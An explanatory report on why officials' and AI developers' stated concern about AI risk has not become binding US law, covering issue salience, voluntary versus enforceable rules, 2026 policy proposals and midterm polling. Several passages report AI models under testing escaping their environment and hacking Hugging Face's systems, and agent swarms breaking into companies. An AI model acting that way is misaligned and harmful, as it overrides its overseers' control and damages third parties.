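# Why agreement on AI risk among officials and developers may not become public debate or binding law, and what could change that

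## What does it take for agreement on AI risk to become law?

Many government officials and heads of technology companies now say publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) carries serious risks. They worry that it could help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons, and some worry about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Governments and companies have responded mostly with statements and promises. On 29 September 2026, for example, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary.

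Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislatures can impose duties on them, and regulators can enforce those duties. Government testing institutes can examine the models but usually have no power to punish. Advocacy groups press for stricter or looser rules, and voters elect the legislators.

### Opinion, salience and action

A person can favour strict rules for AI but rarely think about the issue and never vote because of it. Opinion is the side someone takes, salience is how much weight they give the issue compared with others, and action is what they do about it, such as voting, donating, protesting or ringing a legislator's office.

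Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, gave the difference between opinion and salience a mathematical form. For each issue, he takes the distance between what a voter wants and what the voter is getting, and multiplies it by the weight that the voter puts on the issue:

importance as a problem = weight × |what the voter wants − current policy|

The weights across all issues add up to one, so an issue can gain weight only if others lose it. In an invented example, a voter wants AI policy to be 8 points stricter on a ten-point scale but gives AI a weight of only 0.02. She also wants housing policy to move 3 points and gives housing a weight of 0.3. Multiplying each distance by its weight gives 0.16 for AI and 0.9 for housing. A politician who moved housing policy one point in her direction, worth 0.3, would please her more than one who gave her everything she wanted on AI.

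The weight people give an issue is hard to observe. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, but Wlezien objects that the answers mix weight with distance. In US data from 1973 to 2000, mentions of the economy rose when the economy got worse, which need not mean that people had started to care more about economics in general. Asking about the most important "issue" instead does little to solve this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found that the two questions produced strikingly similar answers and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". A low ranking for AI on a list of national problems is therefore some evidence of low salience, but it may also mean that other problems, such as wars and prices, looked worse that month.

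Some citizens care so intensely about one issue that they write letters, protest and give money. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for the political science site Good Authority, call these groups "issue publics" and use them to explain why some popular policies never become law. Polls show majority support for gun control in the United States, for instance, but its opponents, though fewer, are far more motivated.

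Calling an issue personally important seems only weakly linked to voting on it. In *More Important, but for What Exactly*, Leeper and Robison used US election surveys from 1980 to 2008 to test whether a candidate's position counted for more among voters who said the issue was important to them personally. Of 48 tests, eight were positive and statistically significant, where chance alone would produce two or three. They also ran an experiment that randomised the positions of fictional candidates on five issues, and again found little sign of a consistent effect. A politician who sees a poll in which most people want AI regulation therefore has reason to ask how many of them would do anything if it never came.

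### Declarations, commitments, standards and rules

People who agree about a risk can put that agreement in writing in several ways. In a declaration, governments or individuals state a shared view or aim. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise. No court or regulator can enforce the promise itself, though a company that lies to its investors about it may break securities law. A technical standard describes how to do something, such as assess a system's risks, and is binding only when a law or contract requires it. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is roughly this kind of document. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the US privacy group EPIC, lists the framework as voluntary. A binding rule is a legal duty whose breach can lead to a penalty, an order or a lawsuit.

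A declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty or a statute and still bind no one, as Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Concept of Legalization*. They sort texts along three dimensions. Obligation is whether the text legally binds anyone. Precision is whether it states unambiguously what conduct it requires. Delegation is whether third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply it. A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. Technical standards tend to be precise but not binding. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body.

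Agreements can also change along these dimensions over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but mostly general, and two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which was precise and detailed. Abbott and colleagues do not claim that harder law is always better, and a soft agreement may be the only one that parties will sign. A voluntary accord on AI could in principle develop in a similar way.

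Companies can also come under considerable pressure to join a "voluntary" scheme. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, two models made by the frontier developer Anthropic, and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Two months later the administration completed a "voluntary framework" for reviewing such models. A company that has just seen a competitor forced to withdraw its models may not feel free to decline. But this pressure depends on officials' choices, and neither the company nor the public can look up in advance what is required.

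### One promise, rewritten until a regulator could enforce it

A rule is enforceable in practice if it defines a duty and some body can detect a breach, prove it and impose a penalty that matters. Abbott and colleagues' scheme covers only part of this, because they deliberately left out whether anyone implements or obeys the rules.

In July 2023, seven companies made a promise much like "we will test models before release". According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they committed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", partly by independent experts. The rewritten versions of this promise below are illustrations and don't come from any actual bill.

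**A defined duty.** The promise leaves open which models it covers, what the tests look for and what counts as release. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on security policy, noted that an accompanying White House document limited the 2023 commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under a literal reading, a company could release a model equal to the best on the market without testing it. The 2026 framework's wider definition includes models that "match or exceed" today's most advanced ones, but somebody still has to decide which models those are. A better version might read: *Before a developer gives anyone outside the company access to a model on the regulator's list, it must test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, using the methods in the annex.* That wording still exempts models used only inside the company, so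 its drafters would have to decide whether to cover them.

**A law needs a way to detect a breach.** The company could now break the rule without anyone outside knowing, so the drafters add: *The developer must send the regulator its full results thirty days before release, keep the test records for five years and let an independent auditor inspect them.* Current arrangements go part of the way. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets companies submit models for federal review up to thirty days before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026), but does not require them to. The public cannot read the framework that followed in August (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), so outsiders cannot check a company's conduct against it. The September accord provides for external auditors, but it sets up no common government-appointed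 auditor and specifies no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), which seems to leave each company room to choose both its auditor and its tests.

**A body able to act.** If an auditor finds that a company skipped half the tests, somebody must have the power to act on that finding. The 2023 commitments did not spell out who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, the Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023). The law therefore needs another provision: *The regulator may demand documents, question staff and order the developer to delay a release until it completes the tests.* The regulator also needs people who can understand the results, and the wording of a statute cannot provide them.

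**A large enough penalty.** A company that considers only money will break the rule whenever the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In another invented example, releasing a model a month early is worth $100 million, and the regulator catches and proves one breach in five. Any fine below $500 million then leaves the company better off breaking the rule. The last line therefore reads: *A developer that breaches this duty must pay a stated share of its worldwide revenue, and the regulator may suspend the model.* Better detection reduces the fine needed. If the regulator caught and proved four breaches in five, a fine of $125 million would cancel the gain.

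A real objection to writing the duty this tightly is that AI changes quickly, so a list of tests that a legislature fixes this year could be useless next year. Abbott and colleagues point to the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which is imprecise but which courts have strong authority to interpret. They regard this combination as a common and effective response to uncertainty. A law on AI could likewise impose a broad duty of care and leave the details to a regulator. The regulator's strength and independence would then matter much more, because the text itself would settle few disputes.

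### From shared concern to enforced law

Textbooks often draw policymaking as a cycle of agenda setting, formulation, legitimation, implementation and evaluation. Public Policy Design's *What does policymaking look like* (2023), a British civil service blog post, reproduces this cycle but advises against using one picture for every purpose, since what policymakers need to do differs from what they would like to do. Real bills skip stages and go backwards. The stages are useful here mainly for identifying who can stop a proposal, and the table shows them for a US federal law.

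| Stage | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Leaders decide that the problem deserves their time | Party leaders, committee chairs and the president, often by doing nothing |
| Bill | Legislators and their staff turn the concern into text | Sponsors who drop it, committees that never vote on it |
| Passage | Both chambers of Congress approve the same text and the president signs it | Either chamber, a large enough minority in the Senate, or the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the veto |
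| Implementation | An agency writes detailed rules and hires staff | Legislators who withhold money or postpone the start date, courts, the agency's own leadership |
| Enforcement | A regulator investigates and brings cases | A regulator without evidence or will, courts that reject its case |

Most concerns stall at the agenda-setting stage. Profwork's *The Public Policy Cycle* describes gatekeepers who decide which problems receive attention from the executive or the legislature. Cairney's *Understanding Public Policy* (2011) describes an easy way to keep an issue off the agenda, which is to present it as dull, or as so technical that only experts should take part. AI testing is easy to present this way. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for policymaking on issues that few voters follow, where organised business has the most influence.

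The obstacles to passing a bill are formal. The US system has many veto points, stages where one person or body can stop a bill. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes harder to change as more actors hold a veto and as their views move further apart. Executive action avoids Congress but can depend on a single person. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Trump called off a signing event for the voluntary review order because he disliked the text, and that he said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He signed a version the following month. A president can also undo executive action. PPC Land compares the new order with a mandatory Biden-era requirement that the Trump administration revoked on 20 January 2025.

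A statute can still be overridden or go unenforced after a legislature passes it. Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A court can suspend a rule, and an agency with too few engineers can leave it unenforced for years.

Suppose, for illustration, that a proposal had a 70% chance of surviving each of the five stages, and that the chances were independent. It would then have about a one-in-six chance of ending in enforcement. In practice the chances are not independent, because a surge of public attention could raise the odds at every stage and a well-funded opponent could lower them. Public attention and industry influence may therefore matter more than any single vote.

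### The puzzle

Surveys have consistently found more support for AI regulation than opposition to it, according to *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of polls by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025). Most people do not trust technology companies to regulate themselves, and heads of frontier developers ask for oversight too. Most commitments on frontier AI nevertheless remain voluntary, although on most issues a public majority and the leaders of the affected industry would make a formidable coalition.

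Low public concern is an obvious possible reason that agreement on AI risk does not become law. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, though several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI and so have a stake in this explanation. But low concern cannot explain everything, because legislatures pass plenty of laws that few voters have heard of, particularly when the industry concerned wants them. If frontier developers do want binding oversight, public indifference should not be much of an obstacle. They may want it only in general terms, and the agreement may break down once someone proposes a particular duty, regulator and fine.

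## What do officials and developers agree on?

"Agreement on AI risk" can mean at least four different things, and each commits a person to more than the one before:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks.
2. Certain risks deserve attention first.
3. Governments should act on them.
4. A law should place a particular duty on particular companies, at their expense, and give a particular body the power to enforce it.

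A chief executive can believe that AI might kill millions of people and still oppose every bill that would regulate her company. The number of people who sign a statement about AI risk is therefore weak evidence of how much they agree on regulation.

### AI carries serious risks

Governments agreed most broadly on AI risk in November 2023, when the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They resolved to identify risks together and to develop national policies. They also said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but they created no legal duty and no body to enforce one.

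In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

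Such warnings can also serve as advertising, because they make the product sound powerful. But people with no AI model to sell share some of the worry. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey of current and former US national security professionals. A third of them expected AI to operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within ten years. Forty per cent saw at least a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 10 million or more people by 2050. The institute's announcement did not give the total number of participants or the number invited, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the work. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer 70 questions about it. But the survey closed before the summer's cyber incidents, which would probably have made the answers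 more pessimistic.

Some researchers reject the claim, or at least its urgent form. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that today's language models are nowhere near threatening humanity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that governments should make society more resilient instead of restricting development. They wrote this before AI agents began breaking into companies in 2026. The break-ins make it harder to call dangerous behaviour hypothetical, but they don't show whether more capable systems would cause a catastrophe.

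### Which risks come first

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing officials and developers have to a shared list of risks. Its 2026 edition covers misuse, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. The report assesses the evidence but deliberately recommends no policies, so a government can endorse all of it and still choose which risks to work on.

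Different groups emphasise different risks. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from US counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Most expected AI to bring more surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%). In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 72% of the national security professionals put adversaries' misuse of AI, for example to build biological or cyber weapons, among their top three concerns. The researchers asked different questions in different years, so the answers don't form a ranking. Still, a county commissioner worried about surveillance and a retired general worried about bioweapons could both sign a statement about "serious risks" but want quite different laws.

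In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework with another set of priorities. According to AP's summary, which does not mention loss of control, the framework called on Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI.

Developers also disagree among themselves, most visibly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter that presented openness as the path to safety, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic did not sign. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic published its own position three days later. In it, Amodei stressed that criminals could misuse models and that authoritarian governments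 might build more powerful ones than the United States. He also said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The disagreement matters for any future rule because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

In mid-2026, one advocate counted 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Only about three had gone much further. The advocate runs a think tank that presses policymakers on these risks, and has said that readers should discount the argument for that reason. Public remarks are also an imperfect measure, because a member may worry without saying so, or mention AGI only to dismiss it.

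The same advocate's team searched 1,534 submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance, and found that fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risk. But the team searched for exact phrases, which misses submissions that make the point in other words, and a later note puts the share that raised something like loss of control at about 7%. Many submissions came from organisations rather than governments, and some of those organisations may have left out concerns they had. About ten groups, most of which had endorsed a call for red lines on AI, drafted a joint submission that named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. The counts are therefore decent evidence that few people raise loss of control in official settings, but weaker evidence of how many believe it is a real risk.

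### Governments should act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following week employees of the leading developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as CNN reported.

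The signatories' request was quite limited. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), and Fortune (2026) described the letter as a request for help in building the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. The government could build all of these tools without ever telling a company to slow down.

Support inside the companies was nevertheless broad. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories from the day of publication, contains 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi. But a senior employee's signature may not reflect company policy. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,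 complained that rival developers' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported.

Six weeks or so later, Amodei asked for more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused catastrophic damage had it been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

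- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once and called on governments to require it of others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

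The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that companies should set standards together while legislation is being passed, because passing laws takes time. He did not want to halt training. Evaluators with good access could detect that a company had broken its word, but nobody could make it stop under a voluntary scheme.

The replies were less united than they sounded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither man fully endorsed the plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

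Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later qualified his position, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Unlike slowing research, keeping a finished model off the market would not address risks that arise inside companies, where the Hugging Face attack began during testing and where AI helps to build better AI. Amodei and Musk could both say they favour "pacing" and still disagree about almost everything a regulator would need to check.

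China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. Later that month, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six company heads, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself. He therefore seems to accept that companies should take precautions, but resists having the government require them.

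A leader can hold that position without thinking the risk is zero. Roussel and colleagues, some of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, model two rival states that choose between pausing and racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the rivals are almost tied, both may race even though they expect racing to end badly, because each fears the other's victory more.

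A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how. Set the value of winning safely at 1, and suppose a government is certain to win if it races and gains nothing if it pauses:

value of racing = 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × cost of catastrophe

The result stays above zero until the catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Two officials who both accept the 15% figure could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one is thinking of human extinction and the other of a very expensive accident. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause serves each state's own interest once its leaders believe a catastrophe would be bad enough.

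Many national security professionals appear to disagree with the president. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was equal to or higher than the maximum they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Hatz and colleagues found that the share of local officials who supported regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. But these officials don't write federal law, they answered before the current models existed, and 52% said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

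### A particular duty, payer and enforcer

Anthropic has gone furthest of the large developers in saying what a binding rule should contain. In June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and wrote that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company had previously concentrated on transparency laws, but it has now published a framework, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes.

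The framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a safety policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards, issue a risk report at least every six months, tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator. Outside testers would check models for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

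This proposal is much closer to an enforceable rule than anything in the Bletchley Declaration or the employees' letter, because it specifies who must act and what they must do. Its penalty, losing the right to sell a model, would hurt a developer more than most fines. Congress would still have to choose the agency, fund it and decide what counts as an unacceptable risk.

Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, where an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. The thresholds exempt small firms and cover Anthropic itself, which is evidence against the simplest form of the accusation, that a leading company is designing rules to keep out smaller rivals. Rules that slow every large developer equally could still benefit a company that is already near the front.

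In November, Amodei (2026) extended the demands from finished products to work inside the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, and to admit independent evaluators, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A regulator could extend the wait and halt training as well as release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules.

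Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period on itself, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company may be willing to accept a longer delay once its competitors have to accept it too, which is the standard reason for an industry to want regulation. Or it may find a long delay easy to recommend while no legislature is about to impose one. Only its conduct when a bill requiring such a delay comes up for a vote would show which explanation is right.

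Even detailed principles can leave the hardest part, enforcement, unsettled. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but asks who would decide what they must contain and whether they were good enough. He expects a company could game them if it wished, and he points out that Anthropic already keeps one compliance document for California's law and a separate scaling policy. He also doubts that a law requiring testing would change much unless a bad result had consequences, since the main developers already test models before release.

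Some legislators think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Casar responded to the November essay by saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", Common Dreams reported. Amodei thinks even a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. So he and Casar would disagree on Casar's bill, even though both think that AI could escape human control and that the government should have the power to stop it.

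Other officials have already accepted binding duties. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the recent break-ins a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Sponsors are the most committed members of any legislature, though, and surveys give only a rough idea of their colleagues' views. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices, or about 2%. The respondents were fairly representative of state legislators, apart from a slight excess of Republicans, but they may have been unusually interested in AI.

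Their case studies are more informative, because they followed what legislators did with actual bills. Early state laws on AI often won support from both parties, partly because neither had a settled position and both trusted academics. The agreement weakened as lobbyists became better organised and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Similarly, Democratic and Republican local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues expected mostly the same harms from AI, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of policies to deal with them. Support also varied by policy, with 72% favouring rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, and 52% favouring audits of AI hiring tools for bias.

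Experts who look closely at legal measures can become less keen on them. In early 2025, researchers at the think tank RAND asked 24 US specialists to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measure against AI catastrophes over three rounds. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that the participants had limited optimism that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical as the rounds went on. A specialist can doubt that a law can pass and still support it, though, and the exercise predates the incidents of 2026. By September 2026, members of both parties in Congress were floating proposals in response to those incidents, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

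By December, the ideas under discussion included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. AP found no clear consensus on which could be included in a final bill, and no agreement on whether federal rules should override state ones. It was also unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

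More officials may support binding rules than say so publicly. Of the 42 cybersecurity specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 93% favoured mandatory regulation to reduce cyber risks from AI. They answered anonymously, and the institute observes that this private consensus has not produced broad public calls for regulation. Officials who doubt that voters are paying attention may be reluctant to speak up, because doing so means opposing the White House and possibly a future employer.

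## How much do voters care about AI?

Some polls support officials who stay quiet about AI because they think voters aren't paying attention, while others support officials who think it has become an election issue. In an NBC News exit poll for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 23% of voters said data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But when the New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters in September which issue mattered most to their vote, only 11 named AI or data centres, according to Nate Cohn of the Times in *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*, a Spanish version of his analysis published by El País.

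Pew Research Center (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote, but it ranked only 11th of 16 issues. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reports that voters in a Gallup poll ranked AI and data centres 10th of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

### Rating an issue and choosing one

The polls disagree mostly because they asked different kinds of questions. Pew had voters rate each of the 16 issues, so a person could call all of them very important. The Times and Siena made each voter choose one. Other polls that made people choose among issues found similarly low figures for AI, including *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) from Puck, a US news company, and *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

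| Pollster | Who and when (2026) | Question, in paraphrase | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts, 5–14 May | Which issue is most important for Congress to make a top priority? | 1% |
| Puck | Voters, July | Which issues facing the country are most and second most important? | 2% first, 4% first or second |
| New York Times/Siena | 1,503 likely voters, 8–13 September | Which issue is most important in deciding your vote? | Under 1%, including data centres |
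| Pew Research Center | Registered voters, before the midterms | How important is each of these issues to your vote? | 44% "very important" |
| NBC News exit poll | People who voted in the midterms | How much of a factor were AI and data centres in your vote for Congress? | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

If 100 registered voters answered exactly as Pew's sample did, 84 would call the economy very important, 73 the future of democracy, 59 immigration and 44 AI. Across all 16 issues, they would give 823 "very important" answers, or about eight each. If a pollster then asked them to choose one issue, they would give only 100 answers in total. If one of the 44 who called AI very important chose AI and the other 43 chose the economy, democracy or something else, AI would fall from 44% to 1% without anyone changing their mind.

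AI's numbers fall further than the change of question would explain, though. If it kept its share of the 823 answers, about five of the 100 voters would choose it. Immigration's numbers fall much less. In a second Times/Siena poll in October, 10% of voters called it the most important problem, according to Financial Express' *Democrats gain ground ahead of midterms*. So about one voter chose immigration for every six who called it very important, compared with about one in sixty for AI. The polls differ in their samples, dates and wording, so these ratios are rough. But they suggest that people who call AI very important nearly always care more about something else.

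The same 100 voters could also produce the exit-poll result, because a voter can call any number of issues "crucial" or "major". CBS News (2026) reported that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. By comparison, 56% is fairly low. Cato notes that AI came last in several NBC exit polls, behind issues such as these. The 56% may exceed Pew's 44% because the exit-poll question also covered data centres, which several candidates had spent months attacking. Some voters will also agree that an issue mattered simply because an interviewer mentions it.

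CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. This probably doesn't independently confirm NBC's 2026 figure, because both may come from the same interviews. In the 2025 elections, NBC, CBS and four other news organisations used a single poll by the research company SSRS (SSRS, 2025).

Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. However, Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey in which opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. That link doesn't establish that data centres changed many votes, because people already angry with President Trump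 may have turned against projects he supported.

A candidate choosing what to campaign on should probably give more weight to poll questions that make voters choose between issues, since few people will pick her over an opponent because of AI. Ratings of AI's importance matter more to a legislator who is about to vote on an AI bill, because an opponent can use that vote against her later and 44% of voters already think the subject is very important.

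### Has concern grown?

In July, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults, including 2,779 registered voters. It asked the voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. Economic issues led with 29%, and AI was not among the answers that at least 4% gave. These results and those from Navigator, Puck and Times/Siena give no sign that AI rose as a top priority between May and mid-September.

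In a memo, a campaign group claims a much bigger change, from 7% to 21%, in the share of people naming AI as a priority in Navigator's polling. Navigator's battleground surveys cannot be the source, because they have no figure for AI before May 2026, when 1% chose it. The claimed rise could come from a different question, perhaps one that let people pick several issues. But the group has an interest in showing growth, so the claim deserves little weight without Navigator's own numbers.

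Opinion on data centres has changed much more clearly. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that 36% of Americans would support a data centre in their community, 32% would oppose it and 32% were unsure (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*). By August 2026, 65% of the 1,000 adults in the survey that Talking Points Memo described were opposed, and in the NBC exit poll 76% of voters were. Some of the difference may come from how easily respondents could answer "not sure" in each poll, and voters differ from adults in general. Still, opposition seems to have grown a great deal in less than a year.

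In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answer. Their expectation was correct if "most important issue" polls are the right measure of how much voters care.

Voters were also less likely to name a party they trusted on AI than on immigration. In the September Times/Siena poll, 42% chose Republicans and 40% chose Democrats on AI, a total of 82%, compared with 97% on immigration. Cohn thought this low total was more revealing than the Republican lead, and joked that 80% of Americans would name a party even on a trivial question. He thought voters had not yet worked out their own position on AI or did not know the parties' positions.

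In the October Times/Siena poll of 3,494 likely voters, Democrats led on AI by 48% to 37%, according to JNS's *Trump approval hits record low as Democrats gain edge ahead of midterms*, a swing of 13 points towards them since the September poll about five weeks earlier. A general move towards the party cannot explain most of this, because the Democrats' lead in the House vote grew by only about two points over that time, from the nearly 9 points in Fox 5 NY's *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink* (2026) to 11. Trump came out against AI guardrails just after the September poll ended, which may have shown voters where he stood. Cato dates the Times/Siena finding of under 1% to October. Either Cato has the wrong month or the October poll repeated the result, in which case the parties' reputations on AI changed without changing the number of people voting on it.

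### Are Democrats more worried than Republicans?

In Pew's survey, 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. The two groups differed less in how they ranked AI, which came ninth of 16 issues for Democratic voters and twelfth for Republican voters. Democratic voters were more likely to call an issue very important on 12 of the 16, all except immigration, violent crime, gun policy and the size of the federal government. Pew's figures add up to an average of about 9.4 "very important" issues per Democratic voter and 7.3 per Republican voter.

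The parties' supporters have differed less over whether to worry about AI at all. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (March 2026) reported that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Russell and colleagues had also found similar support for more regulation across parties.

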